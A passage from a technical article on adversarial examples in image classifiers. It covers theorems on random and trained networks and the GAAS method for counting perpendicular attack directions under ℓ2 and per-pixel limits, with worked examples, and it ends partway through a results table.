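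| Dataset | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Larger images are easier to attack when measured by the change per pixel, which is closer to what a person would notice, but harder when measured by ℓ2 length. The √d rule predicts that the change per value falls by a factor of 6.25 and that the ℓ2 length stays constant. The change per value actually falls by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.8. Nearly all of these networks were adversarially trained, which should weaken the dependence on input size. For undefended networks on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the factor ranges from about 2.6 to 11.5, so √d is only a rough guide.

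One type of network, built on the pretrained image encoder CLIP, complicates the explanation. The researchers kept the encoder's weights fixed, and the network resizes every image to 224 pixels per side, so the encoder and its input size are the same at all four resolutions. The change per value needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 2.6 as image resolution increased, so a larger network input cannot be the reason. Larger images still give the attacker more values to control, and the photographs contain finer detail.

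Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the networks. Some theorems show that geometry alone produces adversarial examples if each class spreads widely through the input space. The researchers estimated that the volume each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as d grows, so the best-known of these theorems gives no useful guarantee for their images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the trend to the networks. Their experiment with copied pixels supports this explanation, because its images differed only in size.

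### One gradient step on a random network

A large gradient at the input does not guarantee that a one-step attack succeeds, because the gradient could change before the step reaches the boundary. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups proved that this rarely happens in random networks. They considered a fixed input of length √d and a fully connected network with random weights, which outputs a single score whose sign determines the class.

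Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version of the argument. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, they show that three things hold with high probability for a network with a smooth activation function:

- The score has a size of at most about 1.
- Its gradient has a length of about 1.
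- Moving the input by a distance R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d.

The boundary would be about 1 away if the gradient stayed constant. Over that distance, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d. For example, if the score is 1, the gradient has length 1 and the attacker takes a step of length 2 against the gradient, a linear score would end at −1. If the gradient never changes by more than 10% along the way, the error is at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the score ends between −1.2 and −0.8 and the label flips.

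A ReLU network needs a separate proof because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. However, a change of length 1 turns an input of length 28 by only about 2 degrees, which switches about 1% of the first-layer neurons if the direction of the change is unrelated to the weights. Bubeck and colleagues present their theorems as confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. They also note that for ReLU networks, a single direction that depends on the weights but not on the input would work as well as the gradient.

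The other theorems extend the result to different depths and widths. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) started this line of work. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed most of the early restrictions. In every case the relative size of the change is about 1/√d, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

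| Theorem | Layers | Condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues (ReLU case) | Two | Somewhat more neurons than input values, but not exponentially many | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
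| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | No upper limit | One gradient step |

The proofs support the linearity explanation to different degrees. Daniely and Schacham show only that the gradient stays large near the input, so an attacker who keeps following it will lower the score until the label flips, though the gradient's direction could change along the way. Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues prove that the gradient barely changes anywhere in a ball around the input. Montanari and Wu prove near-linearity only along the gradient itself. That is enough for a one-step attack, but GAAS also uses perturbations that point only partly along the gradient, and these require the result for the whole ball.

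Daniely and Schacham's result applies to any distribution of inputs, so the vulnerability of these random networks comes from the networks themselves and exists even for tasks where some other classifier would be robust.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, all of a suitable equal width, gives nearly the same score to every input of a given length. Those inputs then all get the same label, so none of them are adversarial examples. For MNIST, d³ is about 480 million layers, far more than any real network has. They do not know how vulnerability changes between a fixed number of layers and d³.

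A network with random weights cannot classify usefully, and training makes its weights depend on the data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start with random weights stay nearly linear after training.

### Training can choose a fragile network when a robust one exists

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It relies on a known result that once the network labels every training example correctly with a low enough loss, its weights keep growing while their direction settles. The final direction satisfies the conditions for an optimum, though perhaps not the best one, of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

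For a linear classifier, this tendency produces robustness because the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples. In a two-layer network, it can make the classifier less robust. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, half in the positive class and half in the negative class. Each input has the value √d in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so for d = 784 the value is 28.

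Consider two networks that both have one neuron per training input:

- In the robust network, each neuron multiplies the value in its position by 1/14 and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 for its own training input. For any other training input it receives −1, so it stays off. The attacker has to lower the large value from 28 to 14 to bring the score to zero, a change of length 14.
- In the fragile network, each neuron multiplies the value by 1/28 and subtracts nothing. It still outputs 1 for its own input, but for every other input it receives exactly 0, so the slightest increase switches it on. To attack a positive input, the attacker adds 1/7 to each of the 392 positions that belong to negative inputs. Each negative neuron contributes only about 0.005, but together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2.8.

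The fragile network has smaller weights, so it better meets the criterion that training tends to satisfy, but the example does not prove that training would produce this particular network. The theorem is more general. It applies to m training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to each other, with a fixed share in each class, and every network that satisfies its conditions is fragile. A single vector of length about √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the class, flips the label of every training input. A robust network also exists, for which flipping a label requires a change of length proportional to √d.

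The theorem applies only when the number of training inputs is at most a fraction of d if they are orthogonal, or about √d if they point in random directions. MNIST, with 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, is far outside this range. In experiments on random inputs with random labels, Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. One direction still flipped at least 92% of the training examples with a change of length well below √d. The length needed barely changed when the number of neurons varied from 100 to 8,000.

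#### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to inputs outside the training set and to much larger training sets. The data form k clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. When the training set is large enough to include every cluster, the trained network labels nearly all new inputs correctly. However, a single vector of length about √(d/k) flips nearly all of those labels, even though a network exists that withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

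Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing two classifiers. The robust network has one neuron per cluster, so near any input its score depends on only one cluster's direction. A linear classifier that adds up the centres of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones is sensitive to all k directions. Its gradient is therefore about √k times as long for a score of similar size, and a change 1/√k as long can flip the label. They prove that the trained ReLU network is also sensitive to all k directions, even though it is not linear.

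This differs from a strict version of the linearity explanation. A ReLU network can represent the robust solution, but training leads to one that resembles a linear classifier in the respects relevant to attacks. The theorem also gives an example of transfer, because the vector that flips the labels depends only on the data and therefore fools every network that such training could produce.

The effect is weaker than in random networks. If d is 10,000 and there are 100 clusters, the perturbation is about 10% of the input's length, ignoring constants, compared with about 1% for a random network. With only a few clusters, the theorem does not guarantee a small perturbation.

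Later papers both strengthen and limit this conclusion. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that a network trained by gradient descent on similar clustered data withstands changes only about 1/√k as large as the robust network can. However, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers when the cluster centres are orthonormal, so clustered data and gradient training are not enough by themselves to make a network fragile. Frei and colleagues' theorem also covers orthogonal centres, so the two results must differ in another assumption, such as the type of network.

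Changing the training objective also changes the solution that training approaches. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that when logistic regression is trained on worst-case ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient descent moves towards the direction with the largest margin under attack. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrank exponentially with √d, while the new one allows much larger steps. Both proofs concern linear classifiers, where the problem is convex.

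#### Directions that training never touches

Training can also leave part of the random initial weights unchanged, namely the component of each first-layer weight vector that is orthogonal to all the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* uses these components to construct an attack. The attack adds them up over all the neurons, reversing the sign for neurons that raise the score. Moving the input along this sum lowers the score through many neurons at once, much as in the random linear score.

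The bounds in the proof imply that the perturbation length needed is proportional to the score and to √(d/ℓ), where ℓ is the number of unused dimensions. It is also longer if few of the neurons that lower the score are active at the input. If the 631 MNIST dimensions that account for only 5% of the variance were completely unused, √(d/ℓ) would be 1.11, so an attacker restricted to those dimensions would need only a slightly longer perturbation. Real digits do vary slightly in these dimensions, so training can change the weights there, and a penalty on large weights would shrink what remains of the initial random weights. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) separately analyses perturbations along the data's subspace and off it.

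### Networks outside the theorems

The theorems that predict fragility in trained networks all concern two-layer networks with two classes and ℓ2 perturbations. The theorems by Vardi and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues also describe the limit of very long training. To approach that limit in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far longer than people train ordinary classifiers. No theorem here covers a trained deep convolutional or residual network on real images.

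For deeper trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, after rescaling every image to a length of 28. They then used gradient descent to search for an adversarial example for each of 1,000 digits. For most digits, they found one within a distance of a few units, the same order of magnitude as the distance of about 1 predicted from the random linear score.

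## Counting orthogonal attack directions from one gradient

Daniely and Schacham searched for one adversarial example per digit, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many mutually perpendicular adversarial directions as possible at each input. Their GAAS method computes these directions from a single gradient. It assumes that the loss is linear near the input, which turns the search into a geometry problem with an exact solution, and then tests that solution on the real network.

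### The problem in terms of the gradient

For an input x with correct label y, Tramèr and colleagues look for mutually orthogonal perturbations r₁, …, r_k. Each has an ℓ2 length of at most ε and raises the loss by at least γ:

J(x + r_i, y) ≥ J(x, y) + γ

Here γ is the increase in loss that should be enough to cause an error. No simple rule gives its value, because with ten classes the loss alone guarantees a correct prediction only below ln 2 and an incorrect one only above ln 10. If the right label starts with a probability of 0.9, an error is impossible when the loss increases by less than 0.588 and certain when it increases by more than 2.197.

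The first-order approximation replaces the condition on the loss with g·r_i ≥ γ, so the network now enters the problem only through its gradient g. With ‖g‖ for the gradient's ℓ2 norm, a perturbation that uses the whole budget meets this condition when the cosine of its angle to g is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The denominator is the predicted gain from a full step along the gradient, so α is the share of that gain that each perturbation must achieve. A shorter perturbation would need a larger cosine with the gradient, so using less than the full budget has no advantage.

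### How many perpendicular vectors can lean towards the gradient

Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper answers the geometric question. For any α between 0 and 1, the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors in d dimensions whose cosine with g is at least α is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof has two halves, one showing that no larger set exists and one constructing a set of this size.

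The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If r₁, …, r_k are perpendicular unit vectors, then g·r_i is the length of the part of g that lies along r_i, and the squares of these parts cannot add up to more than the squared length of g:

(g·r₁)² + … + (g·r_k)² ≤ ‖g‖²

Each term on the left is at least α²‖g‖², so the sum is at least kα²‖g‖². This gives kα² ≤ 1, and hence k ≤ 1/α². A vector whose cosine with the gradient is 1/2 accounts for a quarter of the gradient's squared length, so at most four such vectors can be perpendicular to one another, even in a million dimensions. The other limit, d, is the largest number of perpendicular directions in the space.

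The construction starts with the vector z that has 1/√k in each of its first k positions and 0 everywhere else. This vector has length 1, and its cosine with each of the first k coordinate axes is 1/√k, which is at least α because k is at most 1/α². We can then rotate z and these axes together until z points along the gradient g. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the k rotated axes are still perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with g.

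Tramèr and colleagues build the rotation from two simpler ones. The first turns g onto the first axis, and the second is the inverse of the rotation that turns z onto the first axis. Together they turn g onto z, and the first k rows of the combined rotation matrix are the required vectors.

Four dimensions are enough to see the result. Let g = (1, 0, 0, 0) and α = 1/2, so that k = 4. These four vectors work:

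- r₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
- r₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- r₃ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- r₄ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each has length 1 and a dot product of ½ with g. Any two of them are perpendicular. For example, the dot product of r₁ and r₂ is ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. All four have the same first entry and differ only in the three entries where g is zero. Their average is (½, 0, 0, 0), which points along the gradient.

### The formula for the count

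Putting α = γ/(ε‖g‖) into the lemma gives the predicted direction count:

k = min(⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋, d)

If a full gradient step cannot raise the loss by γ, then α is greater than 1 and the count is zero.

The 2017 paper inverts the ratio for α, giving ε‖g‖/γ instead of γ/(ε‖g‖). The number of directions that work grows with the budget ε and shrinks as the required increase in loss γ grows, but the informal summary that follows states the reverse. The lemma and its proof are correct, and two later papers state the relation correctly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which has the same lead author, gives the gain that each of k perpendicular vectors can achieve as ε‖g‖/√k. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting deepfakes, gives the limit on k as ε²‖g‖²/γ².

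Suppose the budget is ε = 5, the gradient has length 0.4 and the required increase in loss is γ = 0.5. A full step along the gradient would increase the loss by 5 × 0.4 = 2, four times as much as needed. So α = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and k = 1/α² = 16. The inverted ratio would give α = 4, which is impossible because α is a cosine. Each of the 16 perturbations makes an angle of about 75.5 degrees with the gradient. It moves the input 1.25 along the gradient and 4.84 at right angles to it, so most of the movement is in a direction where the linear approximation predicts no change in loss.

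The count rises with the square of the budget. With the same gradient and the same γ:

| Budget ε | Required cosine α | Widest allowed angle from the gradient | Predicted count k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | none | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 60° | 4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 75.5° | 16 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 82.8° | 64 |

A direction count therefore means little without its budget. Doubling ε quadruples the count, although nothing about the network has changed.

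### The algorithm

The lemma predicts how many directions should work, and the network itself decides how many do. For one input that the model labels correctly, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient g with one backward pass, and divide it by its length to get the unit vector u.
2. Choose a list of values for γ. For each one, calculate k from the formula, and skip the value if k is zero.
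3. Take any k perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k. Let z = (q₁ + … + q_k)/√k and v = z − u.
4. Build the candidates r_i = ε(q_i − 2(v·q_i / v·v)v).
5. Add each candidate to x, bring the result back into the range of valid inputs, and run the model on it.
6. Count the candidates that the model misclassifies. After trying every γ, report the largest count.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the rotation in the proof with a reflection that swaps z and u. A reflection also preserves lengths and angles. This one needs no d × d matrix, which would have more than 22 billion entries for an ImageNet photograph. With the coordinate axes as the q_i and a budget of 1, it produces the four vectors in the example above.

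The axes are a poor choice for images, however. With ε = 5 and k = 16 on an MNIST digit, each candidate would change one pixel by about 4.7, but the whole range from black to white is only 1. Random perpendicular vectors spread the change over many pixels instead.

#### Why the method tries several values of γ

When Tramèr and colleagues do not know which γ corresponds to an error, they try several values and keep the one that yields the most misclassified perturbations. The value of γ affects the candidates only by setting their number, k, so this amounts to trying sets of different sizes. A larger set contains more vectors, but they are less closely aligned with the gradient.

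The sweep also corrects for the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, which is present even when the classifier is exactly linear. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a score whose gradient has length 1, and it gives an input a probability of 0.9 for the right class. The score is then ln 9, or 2.197, which is also the distance to the boundary. The loss gradient has length only 0.1, and the loss has to rise by 0.588 to reach the boundary. With a budget of 5, the formula gives α = 0.588/(5 × 0.1) = 1.18, and so predicts no successful directions. In fact there are five, because each of five perpendicular vectors of length 5 can move the input 5/√5 = 2.236 towards the boundary. The formula misses them because it assumes the loss rises at a constant rate, when it actually rises faster as the input approaches the boundary. The sweep finds the five directions at γ = 0.22, where γ no longer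 equals the real rise in loss and only controls the size of the set.

#### What the reported number guarantees

Every perturbation in the reported count fooled the real model, so errors in the linear approximation cannot inflate the count. For the same reason, the inverted ratio in print need not have affected the measured results. But the errors can make the count too low, because the construction may miss perpendicular directions that would also succeed. The rotation in the proof is not unique, and turning the whole set of directions around the gradient gives another set with the same predicted gains. A real network may respond differently to these sets, so the reported number is a lower bound on the size of the largest possible set.

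The perturbations are exactly perpendicular before the return to valid inputs in step 5, but not necessarily afterward. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which can change both the length of a perturbation and its angle to the others. For example, the changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) to two black pixels are perpendicular. A pixel cannot be darker than black, so clipping turns the second change into (0.1, 0), which is only 45 degrees from the first. This happens often, since more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST digit are exactly black or exactly white, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

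### The count as a restatement of the margin

For a linear classifier, the predicted count depends only on the budget and the distance to the boundary. This relation follows from a lemma by Tramèr and colleagues and a standard fact about linear classifiers. They mention that γ stands in for the distance to the boundary, but they do not write out the relation.

Take a classifier that decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest way to its boundary runs along w, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard show in *DeepFool* (2015), and has the length

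ρ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

A perturbation in any other direction reaches the boundary when its component along this shortest path is at least ρ. With a length of ε, it needs a cosine of at least ρ/ε. Putting α = ρ/ε into Lemma 1 gives

k = min(⌊(ε/ρ)²⌋, d)

When (ε/ρ)² is a whole number, the k perturbations end exactly on the boundary and must be slightly longer to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues have the same problem with their own attack, so they lengthen its final perturbation by 2%.

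This formula explains the northeast and southeast steps in the first example of perpendicular attacks. When the boundary is 0.6ε away, (1/0.6)² is about 2.8, which rounds down to two directions. When it is 0.9ε away, (1/0.9)² is about 1.2, which rounds down to one.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) use "pointwise margin" for the size of a model's output divided by the length of its gradient, which is the ratio |f(x)|/‖w‖. They study attackers who can move an input only within a low-dimensional subspace, and their lower bounds on such an attacker's success rate depend on this margin and on how the subspace is aligned.

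For a linear classifier, then, ρ and ε determine the direction count, and because the count is rounded, it contains less information than ρ. A count of 44 at a budget of 5, for example, corresponds to a boundary distance of about 5/√44 = 0.75. That count is close to the average that Tramèr and colleagues measured on one MNIST network.

#### An average count is not an average distance

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance to the decision boundary for a related network by moving along the fast gradient direction in steps of 0.05 until the label changed. The average distance was 1.64. For that distance, the formula gives 9 directions, far fewer than 44.

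This gap does not refute the relation. The two figures come from different networks, and the gradient direction need not be the shortest way to the boundary. More importantly, the count depends on 1/ρ², so a few inputs very close to the boundary can dominate its average. Suppose half of the digits lay 0.5 from the boundary and the other half lay 2.78 from it. The average distance would be 1.64, but the average count would be more than 50, because the two groups would have 100 and 3 directions. The real counts vary widely, with more than 200 directions for the most vulnerable digits, so 0.75 is not a good estimate of a typical digit's distance from the boundary. Testing the relation properly would require the count and distance for each input.

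#### When the count can differ from the margin

When the boundary is curved, ρ no longer determines the count. If an input lies near the centre of a ball-shaped region of radius ρ and every point outside has the wrong label, a budget slightly larger than ρ makes every direction succeed. The true count is then d, while the formula for a flat boundary gives 1. If the wrong label instead reaches towards the input only in one narrow spike whose tip is ρ away, the formula gives 16 for a budget of 4ρ, but only the direction of the spike works. For a real network, the difference between the measured count and (ε/ρ)² is therefore more informative than the count itself.

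Having more than two classes can also raise the count. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the region a linear multiclass classifier assigns to one label is a polyhedron, with a flat face for each rival class that borders it. Crossing any face causes an error. If two perpendicular faces are each slightly less than ε away, two perpendicular perturbations can cross one face each, although the formula for a single face allows only one. GAAS may miss this pair because it aligns all its candidates with one gradient, which combines the rival classes.

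#### Budgets that are too large

Since k grows with ε², a larger budget gives a larger count. The natural limit on the budget is the distance at which the correct label might change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the case where the correct labels also come from a linear rule, and shows that adversarial examples exist whenever an input is further from the true boundary than from the model's. Combined with Lemma 1, this suggests a ceiling on meaningful counts. If the true boundary is ρ* away and the budget stays below that, the model has at most (ρ*/ρ)² successful perpendicular directions. In the tilted-boundary example, where ρ* = 1 and ρ = 0.087, the ceiling would be 132 if the inputs had at least that many dimensions.

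Goodfellow found an MNIST 4 and 9 that are 2.83 apart, so some perturbations within a budget of 5 can change what a digit is. The directions GAAS tries are unlikely to do this if they spread the change over the whole image, since a budget of 5 is then only about 0.18 per pixel.

### Orthogonal directions are not separate weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as finding "multiple independent attack directions". The directions are independent in the geometric sense, but finding 44 of them does not imply that the network has 44 different flaws.

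Every vector in a set of k has the same component along the gradient, ε/√k, and a perpendicular remainder. Under the linear approximation, the shared component produces all of the gain. In the example with 16 directions, removing the 1.25 along the gradient from any perturbation would shorten it only from 5 to 4.84, but would reduce its predicted gain from 0.5 to zero. Making the network insensitive to movement along the gradient, without changing anything else, would make all 16 attacks fail. A linear classifier is sensitive only to movement along w, however many orthogonal attack directions it has.

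The remainders serve only to keep the perturbations perpendicular to each other. Because the shared components all point the same way, the remainders must point slightly away from each other to compensate, which limits the linear model to 16 successful perturbations. Many more fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. On an MNIST digit, 783 mutually perpendicular directions are also perpendicular to the gradient. Using each one as the remainder of a different perturbation gives 783 perturbations, all 75.5 degrees from the gradient and all with the same predicted gain of 0.5. Any two of them are 86.4 degrees apart, less than four degrees short of perpendicular.

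"Independent" can also mean linearly independent, which requires only that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. If the budget is even slightly larger than the boundary distance, small variations on the gradient step give d linearly independent perturbations that all succeed, so the count would be d for almost every vulnerable input. Orthogonality is a stricter requirement that makes the count informative about the margin, but it does not ensure that the attacks work through different mechanisms. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for directions inside language models, showing that intervening on one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are orthogonal.

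### A cone and not a subspace

Successful perturbations do not form a subspace, although the method's name refers to an "adversarial subspace". A subspace must contain the zero vector and every multiple of each of its vectors, including negative multiples. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that the zero vector is not adversarial, since adding it leaves the image unchanged, and suggests "cone" as the better term. The dimension of this cone varies with ε, and k is the dimension of its slice at a fixed ε.

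The linear approximation makes the difference precise. Let r₁, …, r_k be GAAS perturbations of length ε, each with the same predicted gain G, which is at least γ. Combine them with weights c₁, …, c_k, none of them negative and at least one positive, and rescale the result to length ε. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the combination has length ε√(c₁² + … + c_k²) before rescaling, and its gain afterwards is

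G × (c₁ + … + c_k) / √(c₁² + … + c_k²)

The fraction is at least 1, because squaring the sum of the weights gives all the squares plus cross terms that cannot be negative. So every such combination gains at least as much as each perturbation in it. In the example with 16 directions, an equal mixture of two gains 0.71 instead of 0.5. An equal mixture of all 16 gains 2, the most the budget allows, because this mixture is the gradient step itself.

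A combination with negative weights may not increase the loss. Reversing a perturbation changes its predicted gain from 0.5 to −0.5, so the loss falls and the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Subtracting one perturbation from another gives a predicted gain of zero. Only combinations with non-negative weights are sure to work, and they form a cone around the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by their successful directions fooled the network in 99% of cases. This is surprising if they sampled the whole span, because under the linear approximation half of all directions in it lower the loss, and only about one in six is close enough to the gradient's direction to succeed. If they combined the successful directions using only non-negative weights, every draw should succeed, but they do not specify which weights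 they used. Either the weights were non-negative, or the network's errors extend well beyond what the linear approximation predicts, perhaps because a reversed perturbation of that length can push a digit into some other wrong class.

The cone includes every direction within the allowed angle of the gradient, so it extends into all d dimensions, while k counts only the mutually perpendicular directions that fit inside it. A high k doesn't mean that a random change is likely to succeed. In three dimensions, 37.5% of all directions lie within 75.5 degrees of a given one, but in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, the share is less than one in a trillion because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

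Cones also appear when an attacker faces several models. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) considers the perturbations that, to first order, lower the confidence of every model in a group. These form a convex cone, so adding two of them gives another. For a single model, this cone is the half of the space on the gradient's side. It is much wider than the cone of successful perturbations, because its directions only have to raise the loss, while a successful attack also has to reach the decision boundary within the allowed perturbation size.

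## Per-pixel limits, other search methods and the counts measured

Lemma 1 counts perpendicular perturbations under a limit on their Euclidean length. Most attacks on photographs instead limit the change to each pixel, and a GAAS perturbation can exceed that limit by concentrating its length in a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues left the count under a per-pixel (ℓ∞) limit as an open problem. They then solved it with Alexey Kurakin in an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

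### Perpendicular perturbations under a per-pixel limit

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best single step is the sign step, which has a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₁. The problem is to find k perpendicular perturbations that each keep as much of this gain as possible.

A simple solution is to divide the pixels into k blocks and have each perturbation take the sign step in only one block. No two perturbations change the same pixel, so their dot products are all zero. But each uses only 1/k of the pixels and so achieves, on average, only 1/k of the full gain, or 1% with 100 blocks. Most of the allowed change goes unused, since changing every other pixel by ε as well would not increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm.

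Perturbations that change every pixel by ε can still be perpendicular if any two of them agree in exactly half of the pixels and disagree in the other half. They cannot all follow the sign of the gradient everywhere, so each has to go against it in some places. A regular Hadamard matrix shows where. It is a k × k table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular and every row adds up to √k. For k = 4, one such matrix is:

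```
+1  +1  +1  −1
+1  +1  −1  +1
+1  −1  +1  +1
−1  +1  +1  +1
```

Every row adds up to 2, which is √4. The dot product of the top two rows is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the dot product of every other pair is also 0.

Each perturbation is one row repeated to cover the whole image, multiplied entry by entry by sign(g), and scaled by ε. A +1 in the row moves a pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and a −1 moves it the other way.

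Take an image with eight pixels and the gradient g = (3, −1, 2, −2, 1, −4, 2, 1). The absolute values add up to 16, so the full sign step gains 16ε. The four rows, each repeated twice, give these perturbations:

| Perturbation, in units of ε | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 10ε |
| (1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) | 8ε |
| (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 6ε |
| (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1) | 8ε |

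Each perturbation follows the gradient in six pixels and opposes it in two. The average gain is 8ε, half the full gain. Four blocks of two neighbouring pixels would gain 4ε, 4ε, 5ε and 3ε, which is half as much on average.

With k directions, each Hadamard perturbation keeps about 1/√k of the full gain, so with 100 directions it keeps 10% instead of 1%. No set of k perpendicular vectors with entries of ±1 can be better aligned with sign(g). The proof is the same Pythagorean argument as for Lemma 1, with sign(g) in place of g.

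The equal row sums are essential. Multiplying the four vectors in the earlier example for Lemma 1 by 2 also gives the rows of a Hadamard matrix, but those rows add up to 4, 0, 0 and 0. Using that matrix here would produce one full sign step and three perturbations with no alignment to sign(g).

Regular Hadamard matrices exist only for orders of the form 4u², where u is a whole number. The researchers used orders 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. A count of 50 is therefore possible only if some perturbations in a set of 64 or 100 fail.

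#### Uneven gradients

The share of 1/√k is exact for sign(g), but it holds for the real gradient only in expectation. In the eight-pixel example, the gains range from 6ε to 10ε because the pixels' derivatives differ in size. The perturbation with the 10ε gain gains the most because it opposes the gradient at the fourth and eighth pixels, where the derivatives are fairly small. The researchers therefore shuffle the pixels at random before applying the matrix, which gives every perturbation the same expected gain of ε‖g‖₁/√k.

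This caveat usually matters little for a large photograph. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the gains of 100 perturbations typically differ from their expected value by about 2% for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values and by about 27% for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels.

The construction from Hadamard matrices is no longer optimal if a few pixels account for most of the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels and its gradient is (1, 0). The perturbations (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) are perpendicular, and both achieve the full gain, although the 1/√k rule with k = 2 would give each only 71%. A count from Hadamard matrices is therefore a lower bound, like the ℓ2 count.

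Setting the expected gain equal to the required increase in loss γ gives a predicted count of about (ε‖g‖₁/γ)². The ℓ∞ bound from Hooda and colleagues contains the same expression when there is only one model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that ‖g‖₁ grows as √d in ordinary networks, so the predicted count grows in proportion to d if ε and γ are fixed. Doubling the width and height of an image would therefore quadruple the predicted count.

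### Searches that build the set one direction at a time

GAAS chooses all k directions together. Tramèr and colleagues also tried two methods that find perturbations one at a time, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until the search fails.

One method uses a second-order approximation, which adds the curvature of the loss to the linear prediction. It looks for the r within the budget that maximizes

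g·r + ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. After finding a solution r₁, it removes from g and H everything that lies along r₁ and solves the problem again.

The class scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero or undefined everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, to give the method some curvature to use. The second derivatives were still small, and the best perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient. Removing that direction left almost no gradient and too little curvature to compensate, so the best remaining perturbation did not fool the network. The average count of adversarial directions was 1.00.

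That result comes from the order of the search. In the earlier example with 16 directions, each GAAS perturbation accounts for one sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. The second-order method's first perturbation accounts for nearly all of that squared length, so the method would find only one direction even in a network that has dozens.

The other method uses convex optimisation and searches only the region around the image where a ReLU network is exactly linear. Tramèr and colleagues adapted it from an attack by Bastani and colleagues. It looks for a perturbation that meets three conditions:

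- The altered image stays in the same linear region as the original.
- The perturbation is within the budget.
- The class that was second most likely now scores higher than the original one.

All three conditions are convex, so a solver can find a solution or establish that none exists. Each further round adds the condition that the new perturbation must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On the fully connected MNIST network, this found an adversarial example for 93% of test digits. It found 47 perpendicular directions for the most vulnerable digit, but the average was far lower:

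| Search method | Average number of directions, fully connected MNIST network |
|---|---|
| Second-order approximation (with hyperbolic tangent units) | 1.00 |
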